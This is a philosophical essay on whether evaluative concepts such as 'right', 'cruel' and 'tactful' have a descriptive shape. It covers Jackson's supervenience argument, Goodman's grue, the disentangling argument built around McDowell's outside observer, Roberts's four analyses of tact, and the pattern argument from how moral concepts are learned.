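Whether *L* matters for shapelessness depends on which of two conceptions of properties step 5 uses. David Lewis distinguished them in *New Work* (1983). On the *abundant* conception, any set of actual and possible things has a matching property, which a thing has if and only if it belongs to the set (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*). The Eiffel Tower, a particular teaspoon and the first dinosaur to hatch therefore share a property that nothing else has. *Natural* properties, by contrast, mark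 real similarities, such as having a certain electric charge. This sense of "natural" is unrelated to naturalism in ethics.

Abundant properties make step 5 easy to defend, because no two of them belong to exactly the same possible things. But we learn very little about what things have in common from the abundant properties they share. Schroeder (2018), in *Willing Belief*, observes that if every set of possible things has exactly one property, any two things share as many properties as any other two. The eight cases in the guest-list table, for example, form 2⁸ = 256 sets, and any two cases belong together to 2⁶ = 64 of them. So cases 3 and 7, which differ in only one answer, share 64 properties, the same number as cases 3 and 6, which differ in all three.

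The predicate "green or square" has the same problem. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, points out that it applies to a green circle because of its color and to a red square because of its shape, and being green does not resemble being square. Satisfying the predicate does not make the two things alike in any respect. Adding infinitely many more disjuncts would not guarantee a similarity either.

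However, *L* exists whether or not right acts have anything descriptive in common, so it is not evidence either way. Red things are all scarlet or crimson or some other shade of red, and they still resemble one another in being red. Yablo, in *Red, Bitter, Best*, notes that every property is equivalent to some disjunction. He borrows a better test from Lewis, on which a property is disjunctive to the extent that it is much less natural than the properties joined by "or". For example, someone could write the airline's charge for large bags as an infinite list of measurements, but the list would conceal the short rule behind it. *L* might conceal a similar rule for right acts.

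Väyrynen states the shapelessness thesis in terms of real similarity. Someone can therefore accept all six steps of Jackson's argument, with properties understood as abundant, and still believe that rightness is descriptively shapeless. They would only have to agree that some descriptive predicate ascribes the same property as "right".

Stratton-Lake thinks she need not even agree that this property is descriptive. Someone who learns that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same planet learns nothing about what that planet is like. Similarly, learning that "right" and *L* ascribe the same property would not reveal what sort of property it is. He borrows an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that the pleasures of food, art and company share no sensation and are alike only in being feelings that people apprehend as desirable. If that is correct, "pleasant" and "desirable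 feeling" might ascribe the same evaluative property. Stratton-Lake suggests that right acts, too, might resemble one another only in being right.

Streumer can reply that he counts a property as descriptive if a descriptive predicate can ascribe it. *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) adds that the predicate must do so "non-accidentally". The conclusion does follow on this definition, but it is much less surprising. Schroeder shows that such definitions can require very little. For any set of possible acts, we can form the predicate "is this act in this world, or that act in that world, or ...", with each act serving as its own name, as Streumer allows. This predicate applies to exactly the acts in the set, and constructing it does not require supervenience. *L* does need supervenience, because it describes acts in general terms and does not just name them, but the descriptions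 on the list still need not resemble one another.

Streumer is also not committed to strange disjunctive properties. He holds that a predicate and the property it ascribes can differ in structure, so *L* could be disjunctive even if the property is not. He also does not assume that every set has a corresponding property. As Schroeder reconstructs the argument, *L* ascribes a property because it necessarily applies to the same things as "right", which ascribes one if there are any normative properties. This avoids one objection but makes *L* depend on "right". If we think *L* picks out a genuine property only because it matches "right", we cannot use *L* to show that right acts belong together in descriptive terms.

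Streumer has another argument, which would show that rightness is descriptive whether or not right acts are similar. If utilitarianism is true, the short descriptive predicate "maximises happiness" applies to all and only right acts, and by step 5 rightness is a descriptive property. Streumer thinks that whether rightness is descriptive depends on its nature and cannot depend on which moral theory is correct. He concludes that rightness is descriptive even if a more complicated theory is correct. Stratton-Lake replies that the nature of rightness could itself determine which theory is correct. For example, Moore once argued that being right just is producing the best outcome. If he was correct, any theory that permits a worse outcome is false.

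Whichever side of this exchange is right, the *shape* of rightness clearly does depend on which moral theory is correct. According to utilitarianism, right acts are descriptively alike, assuming that happiness is descriptive. W. D. Ross held instead that different acts are made right by different features, such as keeping a promise or helping someone in need. *L* exists on his view too, but nothing guarantees that all right acts are descriptively alike.

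### Grue, and continuing the list

Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), shows why the difference between abundant and natural properties matters to someone who has seen only some of the cases. A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date, such as the first day of 2100, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. From the same evidence, someone who concludes that all emeralds are green expects the first new emerald examined in 2100 to be green, while someone who concludes that all emeralds are grue expects it to be blue.

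Whether the definition of "grue" needs to mention a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose a thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before 2100 and it is blue, or if no one does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as applying to things that are grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then. Her definition of "green" would mention a date, so the date alone is not a good reason to dismiss "grue". Goodman's own answer was that people prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it in predictions. On Lewis's view, being green is a more natural property than being grue, because green things really resemble one another and grue things need not. Some philosophers doubt that properties differ in this way independently of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes their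 view that people mistakenly project their own concerns and purposes onto the world. If these doubters are right, whether cruel acts have a descriptive shape may also depend partly on which groupings matter to people.

Grue is an abundant property, and so is whatever *L* ascribes, but a learner cannot work out what to expect next from the fact that either property exists. Jackson does not expect anyone to learn from *L*. He thinks that "right" picks out whichever descriptive property plays a certain role in mature folk morality, meaning the moral views that people would reach after debate and critical reflection. This could in principle lead someone to a shorter description of right acts. But Yablo objects that morality might develop badly, through self-interest or poor analogies, so "mature" must mean something like "developed in a careful and reasonable way". "Reasonable" is itself evaluative,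 and applying Jackson's method to it is circular, because what is reasonable would then depend on the views that people would reach by developing their current ones reasonably. A learner with only descriptions therefore could not use this account to find the property. Jackson has also argued that people could not learn evaluative concepts at all unless there were a descriptive pattern to find.

Suppose a learner has a million correct entries from *L*. A new act will hardly ever match one of these complete descriptions, so she has to look for something the entries have in common. She can't tell from their membership in *L* whether there is any such thing, or which of their many shared features she should rely on. She has the same problem with a much smaller table. If she has seen the verdicts for the first six guest-list cases, there are four ways to fill in the last two. All four satisfy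 supervenience, and each has its own complete and correct list of cruel cases. If twenty cases were missing, there would be more than a million ways.

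## Could an outsider learn to apply an evaluative concept?

A learner who has a long list of cruel acts, but no idea which act belongs on it next, is in much the same position as an observer McDowell imagined in 1981. The observer watches a close-knit community that has its own conception of some virtue, and he tries to work out which actions its members will count as examples. He may use any description that avoids evaluative words, but he doesn't share the members' admiration for these actions or even try to understand it. Blomberg calls this observer Theo, short for "the external observer". McDowell doubted that Theo could always learn to predict when the members would use their word. Other philosophers turned this doubt into the most common argument against dividing thick concepts into a description and an evaluation.

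### The disentangling argument

Suppose the community's word is "tactful". The argument, which philosophers call the disentangling argument even though its conclusion is that disentangling fails, then goes as follows:

1. If "tactful" meant a description plus a thin evaluation such as "good", that description would fit all and only the tactful acts.
2. If some description fitted all and only the tactful acts, Theo could learn to predict the community's use of "tactful" from descriptive features alone.
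3. Nobody in Theo's position could learn to do this.
4. Therefore, "tactful" does not mean a description plus a thin evaluation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to divide tact into parts has to reject one of them. Hare rejected premise 3, but most later defenders of division accept something like it and reject premise 1.

The argument in this form comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams argued that if a thick concept were a factual element joined to an evaluative one, someone could always produce a second concept that picked out the same features but had no evaluative force. He saw no reason to believe this was always possible. Williams cited McDowell for the point but regarded the underlying idea as Wittgenstein's. Roberts reports that Williams first heard the idea from Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot at a seminar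 in the 1950s. Hilary Putnam and Charles Taylor, among others, later repeated the argument.

Roberts thinks McDowell was making a different point from Williams and Putnam, who ask whether analysis can split the content of a thick concept. McDowell asks whether making an evaluative judgment can be split into detecting a feature and taking an attitude to it, and he asks this even about "good", which is not supposed to have any descriptive content to split off. Williams and McDowell also use the outsider differently. Williams rests his case on the claim that Theo would fail, while McDowell goes on to suggest that Theo would fail because evaluative concepts may have no descriptive shape for him to find.

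Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, find both arguments in McDowell's writings and explain why the one about Theo became popular. The claim that no set of rules captures our evaluative judgments is controversial. On its own, it is also irrelevant to whether thick concepts have parts, since "tactful" could resist rules because it contains "good", which resists them. The claim that we need to make some evaluations to know what is tactful seems much less controversial. Elstein and Hurka accept it for the important thick concepts, and argue that it doesn't undermine the view that these concepts have parts.

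McDowell's main target was non-cognitivism, and an attack on it needs a further premise. Blomberg reconstructs this premise as the claim that if non-cognitivism is true, people genuinely apply a concept only when they respond to the same natural kind of thing each time. The non-cognitivists Blackburn and Allan Gibbard reject this. Blackburn thinks a person can condemn cruelty consistently without finding one feature in everything she condemns, as long as she is troubled when she reacts differently to two acts and cannot find a difference between them. So a non-cognitivist can treat "cruel" as a word that people apply for reasons even if Theo fails.

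### Four analyses of "tactful"

Roberts sets out four ways of analysing "tactful", which she labels RA1 to RA4, for "reductive analysis". She tries the argument on the first three, and adds the fourth later to work out what people who think thick concepts are indivisible have to claim. Each analysis divides the concept into "good" and something descriptive. The simplest is:

**RA1.** An act is tactful if and only if it is *T*, and it is good in virtue of being *T*.

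Here *T* stands for a description of a specific set of features. Suppose, implausibly, that *T* is "steers a conversation away from an embarrassing subject". The words "in virtue of" are there because something might be both *T* and good without being good because it is *T*. A guest's remark might steer the conversation away from an embarrassing subject but be good only because it reminds the host that the oven is on.

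Hare and another non-cognitivist, C. L. Stevenson, held views of this kind. Hare also thought that evaluative judgments are universalizable, meaning that someone who judges an act good because it is *T* is logically committed to judging every other *T* act good. If she is consistent, she will call every *T* act tactful, and *T* alone will pick out exactly the acts she calls tactful. Theo could succeed, since he would only have to notice *T*. If premise 3 is true, RA1 is false, so the disentangling argument does defeat this analysis. Elstein and Hurka agree, although they think the same kind of analysis may fit an ethnic slur for Germans. Anyone who can tell who is German can predict whom the speaker will insult, even without understanding the contempt.

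A defender of division can respond by giving up universalizability:

**RA2.** An act is tactful if and only if it is *T* and is good because it is *T*, where no finite and usable set of rules settles when being *T* makes an act good.

Changing an embarrassing subject may be good at a funeral lunch and bad when a friend has finally brought herself to talk about her divorce. Theo can tell that both remarks change the subject, but he can't tell from this which is tactful, so on this analysis he could not succeed. The argument does not defeat RA2, because premise 1 is false of it: the descriptive part of the concept fits some acts that are not tactful.

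The clause about rules is essential. If someone could write down how context matters, she could add it to *T*, which might then begin "changes an embarrassing subject, unless the person affected wants to discuss it". If she could finish this longer description, it would fit all and only the tactful acts. Theo could then learn it, and RA2 would be RA1 with a longer *T*.

Stephen Burton proposed something similar to RA2 in 1992. On his account, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "courageous" means good because of the *particular* way in which someone holds firm when she has a lot to lose. Holding firm is not always good, and whether it is depends on the characteristics and context of each case, which the word's meaning does not specify.

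Blackburn gives the example of people who say "fat" with a sneer but make an exception for the tenor Pavarotti. Roberts treats this as a case of RA2. Blackburn thinks the word means the same when these people say it as when anyone else does, and that their tone expresses their contempt. But the contempt still affects whom they call "fat" with a sneer, so Theo could not predict the exception from fatness alone.

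The example falls outside the argument only if the exceptions follow no rule. If the sneerers spare only great tenors, Theo can learn "fat and not a great tenor". Philosophers disagree about Blackburn's own view. Elstein and Hurka group him with Hare and Stevenson as giving analyses like RA1, and Blomberg reads him as believing that the sneering "fat" does have a descriptive shape. The example is good evidence that an attitude can affect what a word applies to even when the attitude is not part of the word's meaning. It is much weaker evidence that the exceptions follow no rule, since Blackburn describes only one.

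Elstein and Hurka take another route, which keeps universalizability. Roberts's version for tact is roughly this:

**RA3.** An act is tactful if and only if it is good and has certain features, all of a specified descriptive sort, that make anything with them good. The meaning of "tactful" specifies the sort of feature but not which features.

The sort might be "having something to do with showing concern for other people's feelings". Elstein and Hurka's example is justice in distribution. One person thinks that just distributions of happiness are equal, and another thinks that they match what people deserve. If each had built their favoured feature into the meaning of "just", they would be using different concepts, but they seem to be disagreeing about the same one. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, the two people share a concept that requires only that *some* feature of how the happiness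 is distributed makes the distribution good. Someone who called generous help to a stranger distributively just would still be misusing the word, because helping a stranger is not a distribution.

When Gibbard made an earlier proposal of this kind, Dancy objected that he could not understand how a term could have "not enough descriptive meaning", since any amount would be enough for some purely descriptive concept. Elstein and Hurka can agree that any amount would be enough, and they seem to have a sufficient answer to the objection. The descriptive part of "distributively just" does fix an extension, which consists of all distributions. But "distributively just" applies only to the just ones, and we need an evaluation to determine which those are.

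According to RA3, Theo could in principle find the features that make acts tactful, though he would be very unlikely to. So whether the argument defeats RA3 depends on what premise 3 means. A defender of RA3 can accept the premise if it means that Theo would almost certainly fail, but not if it means that he could not succeed even in principle, because RA3 implies that there is a pattern he could have found.

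The Internet Encyclopedia points out that, on the strict reading of premise 3, the argument also works against anyone who thinks a thick concept has the same extension as some description, whether or not the description is part of its meaning. Someone might hold that tact is a single indivisible concept and also that a certain description happens to fit all and only tactful acts. This combination is unusual but consistent, and Theo's failure would refute it. So the argument is about whether a matching description exists, and it bears only indirectly on whether concepts have parts.

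Elstein and Hurka doubt that RA3 is enough for virtues and vices, and for these they place a second evaluation inside the descriptive part. On their account, a person acts courageously by accepting harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than that harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because what they were defending was worth their deaths. Dying to resist a robber who demands a nickel would be foolhardy. To apply "courageous" correctly, then, we have to know which things are worth dying for, and Theo has no opinion about that.

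Elstein and Hurka treat cruelty in the same way, in reply to two examples of Putnam's. Surgeons who operated before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel, while someone who debauches a young person to stop him fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka suggest that cruelty involves causing some *evil*, from a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons were not indifferent to the pain, and a wasted talent is an evil or at least the loss of a great good. A surgeon who saved lives only for the fee, and cared nothing for the pain, would apparently count as cruel on this account. That seems harsh, but they offer their analyses only as sketches. More importantly, a learner would need the concept of evil to apply the concept of cruelty. Evil is a thin concept, and its instances are even more varied than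 those of cruelty.

Roberts's last analysis combines division with shapelessness:

**RA4.** An act is tactful if and only if it is of a specified descriptive sort and is good because of features it has as an act of that sort, where those features have no descriptive shape across the range of tactful acts.

Unlike RA2, RA4 doesn't require tactful acts to have a specific feature in common, as the people the sneerers despise have fatness in common. Unlike RA3, it holds that there is no definite set of features to find, so Theo could not succeed even in principle. But the argument doesn't defeat RA4, since it doesn't imply that any description fits all and only the tactful acts.

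Theo's failure would therefore rule out RA1 and very little else. RA2 and RA4 both imply that he will fail, as does the view that tact is an indivisible concept without a descriptive shape, and RA3 makes his failure almost certain. People who believe in indivisible thick concepts need some other way to rule out RA4, and Roberts thinks they must claim that calling an act tactful evaluates it without evaluating it as *good*. If a guest tactfully keeps quiet while his host cheats another guest, they could say that he was tactful and leave open whether his tact was good in any respect. This claim may be right, although many philosophers think that calling someone tactful always partly praises him, and nothing Theo does could settle the disagreement.

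### Whether Theo would fail

Premise 3 has had less scrutiny than its importance deserves. Nobody has put a person in Theo's position, and Blomberg complains that the argument rests on a contestable intuition about what would happen to him. Hare had the opposite intuition. He imagined a "hard-bitten person" who can recognise the qualities that people call kind but does not value them. Hare thought this person could predict without difficulty that others would also call someone with slightly different qualities kind, and he was surprised that anyone relied on such a weak argument.

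Blomberg replies that Hare has assumed what he needed to show. Hare's hard-bitten person can extend "kind" to the newcomer because he already has a descriptive sense of the word and the newcomer's qualities are descriptively similar to those of people he already calls kind. McDowell's supporters deny that there is always such a sense, and think the similarity between kind people may itself be evaluative. But when they offer shapelessness as the best explanation of Theo's failure, Hare can answer that there is no failure to explain. Each side's prediction about Theo depends on what it already believes about shape, so the thought experiment gives neither side independent evidence.

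Blomberg nevertheless puts the burden of proof on Hare because his claim is more ambitious. Hare holds that every thick concept has a purely descriptive meaning that someone could separate out, while his opponents need only one genuine moral concept for which this is false. This is fair for the general claims, but it doesn't settle who bears the burden for a particular concept. Saying that cruelty has a descriptive match is no more ambitious than saying that it has none.

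The assumption that there is always a description with the same extension has other critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it Descriptive Equivalence and cites Gopal Sreenivasan's 2001 work on interpreting alien morals, which raises problems with it. If the assumption is false, RA1 fails whatever we think about Theo. RA2 and RA4 are unaffected because neither includes it.

The thought experiment is also underdescribed, although Kirchin is clear about some of its rules. An outsider may follow a friendly insider around for a while and note the descriptive features of everything the insider calls kind. She may not imagine being the insider or draw on her own evaluative concepts, though real anthropologists do. But Kirchin observes that philosophers seldom say which descriptions she may use. They might include people's intentions, or only the movements of their limbs, or even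 the arrangement of subatomic particles.

The observer's evidence could make a great difference. An observer who sees only moving limbs will often be unable to tell a deliberate shove from a stumble, so he would fail to learn even the word "deliberate", which is not evaluative. If he also knows what everyone present wants, believes and feels, he is much more likely to learn "tactful". Some philosophers would object that this gives him evaluative information, since they regard even "suffering" as an evaluative word. People who disagree about Theo may therefore be imagining observers with different evidence.

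It is equally unclear how well Theo has to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes mastering a word's extension to mean something like being able to apply it correctly in new cases and to recognise one's own errors. Few insiders meet this standard perfectly. They argue about whether a remark was tactful, and sometimes change their minds. It would be odd to say Theo had failed if he disagreed with insiders about as often as they disagree with each other. And if he were right nine times in ten after watching a hundred conversations, it's hard to know whether that would count against McDowell's view.

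Kirchin considers the opposite extreme, an outsider who by pure luck produces a complete and correct list of the ways of being kind. He thinks this is possible, so premise 3 is false if it means that success is logically impossible. But he thinks it is so unlikely that it offers little comfort to people who divide thick concepts. He considers it unfair to object that the lucky outsider hasn't mastered the concept because she can't explain why any of the items are on her list. The challenge was to predict, without evaluative understanding, what insiders would call kind, so we can't fault her for lacking that understanding.

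### Predicting, imagining and sharing

Much of the disagreement about outsiders comes from confusing three things an outsider might achieve. A visitor to a village where people care deeply about chastity might learn to *predict* which conduct the villagers will call chaste. She might learn to *imagine* their point of view, so that she can consider a case as they would while still thinking their sexual morality mistaken. Or she might come to *share* their view and value chastity herself.

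McDowell and Williams both accept that an observer can predict how people will apply an evaluative concept without sharing their values. McDowell doubts that an observer could predict the villagers' verdicts without trying to understand their admiration. Williams says an insightful observer can anticipate how people use a concept, but must "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". Hare's hard-bitten person, who predicts verdicts about kindness without valuing kindness, is therefore not a counterexample to either view.

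Hare's misreading is understandable, because the argument's premises are often worded loosely. Roberts first says that outsiders cannot determine a thick concept's extension without making some evaluations, by which she means sharing the insiders' point of view. Elsewhere she says only that they must *engage* with the insiders' evaluations. An atheist can often tell what a devout neighbour will find blasphemous, which is good evidence that outsiders need not share the insiders' point of view. But this is no evidence against the need to engage with the insiders' evaluations, since the atheist may be imagining how the neighbour would feel.

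Blomberg asks how imagining a point of view differs from accepting it. This is hard to answer because Williams cannot say that the imaginative observer has acquired a descriptive equivalent of the concept. If she had, Theo could acquire it too. Ordinary differences in taste may provide part of the answer. Someone shopping for a friend whose taste she finds dreadful can pick out, from twenty lamps, the one he would call elegant. She does not find it elegant herself, so she has not accepted his taste, and she probably couldn't describe what the lamps he likes have in common. She seems to be looking at the lamps as he would.

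This makes it plausible that someone can imagine an evaluative point of view without sharing it. It doesn't show that what her friend likes has no descriptive pattern, since she may be responding to one she cannot state. And she can do this only because her own sense of elegance somewhat resembles his. Kirchin similarly argues that if a visiting anthropologist succeeds by imagining herself as an insider, her concepts were probably not very different from the insiders' to begin with, and she is on her way to becoming an insider.

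Knowing what the insiders approve of is less demanding than imagining. Elstein and Hurka say that to know how a community uses "distributively just", we need to know which features its members *think* make distributions good. A visitor could learn this as a fact about them. She might note that people in this village approve of equal shares and use that to predict what they will call just, which takes no more imagination than recording what they eat. McDowell's Theo doesn't try to make sense of the villagers' admiration, but McDowell doesn't say whether Theo may keep a record of what they admire.

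If Theo may keep such a record, premise 3 looks doubtful for any concept whose underlying evaluations are few and easy to state, though it would still be plausible for other concepts. A visitor who notes that the villagers dislike "showing off" has only replaced one evaluative concept with another, and must now learn to predict what they will count as showing off.

The argument does not show that an outsider must share the insiders' point of view to predict how they will apply the concept, and its best-known defenders deny that this is necessary. It also does not show that the outsider must imagine that point of view. It assumes this in premise 3, that Theo must fail without imagining the insiders' point of view, and uses the premise to reach a conclusion about the structure of the concept. The support for the premise comes from our sense of how badly we would do in Theo's place.

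That sense may be reliable about people but not about every possible learner. A piano tuner can hear that a string is flat without measuring its frequency. If she lost her hearing, she might be unable to do the job, but an electronic tuner still could, because there is a frequency to measure. If RA3 is correct, people are in roughly the same position with tact, and need imagination to predict verdicts because it is their only way to detect a complicated descriptive pattern. If RA4 is correct, there is no pattern for another instrument to detect. It is unclear whether a language model, which is another kind of learner, would count as an outsider, since it learns from text full of insiders' evaluations.

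An outsider who can predict the insiders' verdicts may still not know which acts the concept really applies to. Elstein and Hurka distinguish the extension a community intends for "just" from its actual extension, which depends on what really makes distributions good. Suppose everyone in a village regards jeering at a man with a stammer as harmless fun. A visitor who can predict their verdicts perfectly will know that they won't call it cruel. If she imagines their point of view, she will see why they don't, and if she comes to share it, she will join in. To know whether the jeering *is* cruel, she has to judge for herself whether what it does to the man is bad.

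## Must a learnable concept have a descriptive pattern?

A child hears only a limited number of tactful remarks before she starts judging new ones herself, and she soon gets most of them right. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, think that this success refutes the shapelessness thesis. McDowell's supporters had relied on the failure of Theo, an imaginary observer. Children's success is much better documented, so it seems a firmer starting point.

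### From a few cases to new ones

The argument, often called the pattern argument, is about moral words such as "right". It goes roughly as follows:

1. People learn "right" from a limited number of cases and can then apply it correctly to new ones.
2. They could not do this unless right acts had something in common for them to pick up.
3. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like descriptively.
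4. So what right acts have in common is descriptive, and rightness is not shapeless.

Both sides usually accept the first premise. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, mentions experimental work that some people take to show that our moral judgments are incoherent, but he does not rely on it. The second premise depends on people being finite. There may be infinitely many possible right acts, so nobody learns the word "right" by encountering them all. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the reasoning, a finite learner can master the word only by latching on to something finite that the acts share.

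This conclusion is much stronger than the claim that Jackson's infinitely long predicate *L* exists. *L* exists whether or not right acts have anything in common, and no learner could use it, whereas in this argument every competent speaker has already found the pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also take the argument to refute particularism, because a true statement linking the pattern to rightness would be a moral principle, even if no one had formulated it.

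Jackson, Pettit and Smith illustrate the third premise with a broken promise. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she acted rightly. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgment. Kirchin's chocolate example has much the same structure, but they use theirs to show that descriptive information leads us to our verdicts. It does show this, but each of the three verdicts can depend on descriptive facts without one pattern behind them all.

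The argument is compatible with reversals like these. Garrett Cullity reports, in his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), that Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept holism about reasons. They reject the claim that no finite, exceptionless principles give the descriptive conditions for moral verdicts. Those principles could include many interactions between features, as the one-line rule for the guest list did.

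Jackson, Pettit and Smith also use "pattern" very loosely, as their treatment of games shows. Wittgenstein observed that board games, ball games and so on seem to have no single feature in common, and are related more like the members of a family. Suppose there were only four games. The first two share a feature *F*₁, the second and third share *F*₂, and the third and fourth share *F*₃. No feature belongs to all four, but each game has *F*₁, *F*₂ or *F*₃, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as something the games have in common. Tsu defends them against the objection that this is trivial because any four things share the property of being one of those four. A list of features, unlike a list of the four games, can apply to a fifth thing.

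The list helps a learner only if she can tell which features belong on it. A child who knows the first game might recognise the second by *F*₁, the third by *F*₂ and the fourth by *F*₃, and so reach a game that has nothing in common with the first. But the third game may also resemble gardening, because people do both outdoors, and overlapping similarities give her no basis for excluding gardening from the games.

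"Pattern" could mean either a finite rule in descriptive terms or a real similarity between all the cases. A finite rule doesn't require a real similarity, because it might consist of several unrelated features joined by "or". Particularists of the kind Jackson, Pettit and Smith have in mind deny that there is a finite rule. The shapelessness thesis, as Väyrynen states it, is that there is no real similarity. If learning requires only a finite rule, the pattern argument could succeed against the particularists even if goodness or cruelty is shapeless.

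Jay Garfield doubts that learners have found either. As Tsu reports his objection, human minds are limited, so a pattern that people can learn would have to be short and clear, and it is then strange that nobody has managed to state one even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that the pattern may be enormously complex and that our ability to judge new cases shows we have picked it up. Tsu thinks they need to explain how anyone picks up something so complex without being able to put it into words. That was a reasonable demand in 2000, but it is much less of a problem now that artificial networks routinely learn to recognise faces and voices using rules that none of their designers wrote down.

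### A pattern that only evaluative words can express

Dancy, David McNaughton and Piers Rawling can accept that learners need a pattern without accepting that it is descriptive. They can say that right acts have in common that they are right, or that they are kind, fair or honest, and that this is what the child learns to see. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argues against the charge that learning moral concepts from instances requires the instances to be similar in ways that only a generalist can accept.

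Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that the reply commits particularists to something like Moore's view, on which moral properties are non-natural and unlike any others. Dancy answers that describing his position does not refute it. He is right, but he also thinks it would be bizarre if someone's ability to learn right from wrong depended on a disputed metaphysical claim, so he does not rest his case on the reply.

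A more practical difficulty is how the child gets from what she sees and hears to the evaluative similarity. She might see a boy hide another boy's crutches and hear people laughing. If she recognises this as cruel, and later recognises a silence at a dinner table as cruel, something about the two scenes must have prompted her.

A defender of the evaluative pattern might compare the child to a doctor. One patient with measles has a rash, another has only a fever so far, and a third has no symptoms but a positive blood test. No one sign is present in all three patients, but they all have the virus, and the doctor reaches the same diagnosis each time. Similarly, the child might learn to detect one thing, cruelty, through signs that have nothing in common.

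This makes the reply more plausible than it first sounds, but the comparison fails. The virus causes the signs, so they occur together, and doctors could find out which ones to look for. Cruelty depends on the hiding of the crutches or the silence at dinner, and on their surroundings, rather than causing them. So nothing like the virus groups the signs before anyone judges them, and we still need to explain how the child learned that these two scenes belong under one word. One possible explanation is that she felt something similar both times.

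### Adding two

McDowell's explanation appeals to what people feel, but he approaches it through arithmetic. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. The examples he was given fit the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", and if the teacher gives him a further rule for interpreting "add 2", he may misunderstand that too.

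We are nevertheless confident that ordinary pupils will write 1002. McDowell, following Wittgenstein, thinks this confidence rests on people sharing a "form of life". In a passage by Stanley Cavell that McDowell quotes, this includes sharing a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous, what counts as a rebuke and what counts as forgiveness. We tend to explain our confidence by saying that the pupils have grasped a pattern that already stretches ahead of them like a railway line, but McDowell thinks this picture explains nothing. If even "add 2" has no pattern that is independent of these shared responses, it seems unfair to demand one for "cruel".

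Tsu uses this to suggest that Jackson, Pettit and Smith may have been wrong to look for the pattern in the acts rather than in people's responses to them. The acts might have no descriptive similarity, but people who share a form of life respond to all of them in the same way. His example is an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Tsu says that Chinese observers see this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not understand why the term applies.

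Critics, including Lang and Miller, have mostly objected that the point about rules is too general to show that cruelty lacks a descriptive pattern. Wittgenstein's considerations apply to every concept, including "square" and "add 2", which have a descriptive pattern if anything does. We can write down the rule for "add 2", and a pocket calculator can follow it without having any human reactions. If "cruel" were like "add 2" in this respect, a learner who has only descriptions would have a good chance of learning it. So McDowell still needs a separate argument that cruelty lacks the ordinary kind of pattern that addition has.

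Blackburn objected in 1981 that shared responses do not support McDowell over the non-cognitivist. People laugh at puns, pratfalls and certain silences, and nobody knows what everything funny has in common except that it makes people laugh. Blackburn finds this unsurprising because human reactions are complicated. He can therefore explain why nobody can state a descriptive pattern, and he need not suppose that funniness or cruelty is a real feature that only insiders can see.

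Blackburn's explanation could also help Jackson, Pettit and Smith. If everything funny makes people laugh, then funny things do share a feature that we can state without evaluative words, namely their effect on an audience. An outsider could record this effect, as Theo might have recorded what the villagers admire. Perhaps cruel acts similarly all tend to produce a certain kind of distress in onlookers.

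However, some onlookers are poor judges. People laugh at bad jokes when they are drunk, and a village can find nothing distressing about jeering at a man with a stammer. To match the extension of "cruel", the description would have to mention onlookers who are sensitive, fair-minded and not corrupted by habit, and those words are evaluative. A response that real people share gives us a descriptive pattern in what they *call* cruel, but to identify the acts that are cruel we need the responses of good judges, and then we have to be able to say who the good judges are.

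### Whether words apply "because of how things are"

Tsu notes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith also give an argument that does not depend on how anyone learns. They call it a platitude that predicates apply because of how things are, or that "predication supervenes on nature". They argue that if right acts had nothing in common descriptively, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" so consistently. They point out that people who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and that people who oppose contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't oppose glasses.

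Tsu first answers with the example of "jade", a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. People still apply the word consistently to both and to nothing else. He adds that someone could follow a rule for "grue" just as consistently, even though grue things have quite different colours.

Neither example is much like cruelty. Jade carvers treated the two minerals as one material for centuries because pieces of them can look and feel alike, and chemists distinguished them only in the nineteenth century. So people who learned the word did have a descriptive similarity to guide them, as Tsu half concedes when he mentions that some pieces look similar. "Grue" has no such similarity, but it does have a short descriptive definition, and nobody could use the word without knowing it. The two examples show that people can apply a word consistently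 to things that differ in some important respect, but not that they can do so without either a similarity or a finite rule.

His better point concerns what the platitude actually implies. He divides it into two claims:

- If two things are descriptively similar, the same word applies to both, unless there is a good reason why not.
- If two things are descriptively dissimilar, the same word does not apply to both, unless there is a good reason why it does.

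The examples about abortion and spectacles support the first claim, which is close to supervenience and compatible with shapelessness. Shapelessness could conflict only with the second claim, which is not a platitude. Poisoning a rival and cheating in an exam are very dissimilar, yet nobody thinks that calling both "wrong" needs special justification. If a reason is needed, a shared form of life might supply one, as Tsu suggests, but a particularist could equally say that the reason is that both acts are wrong.

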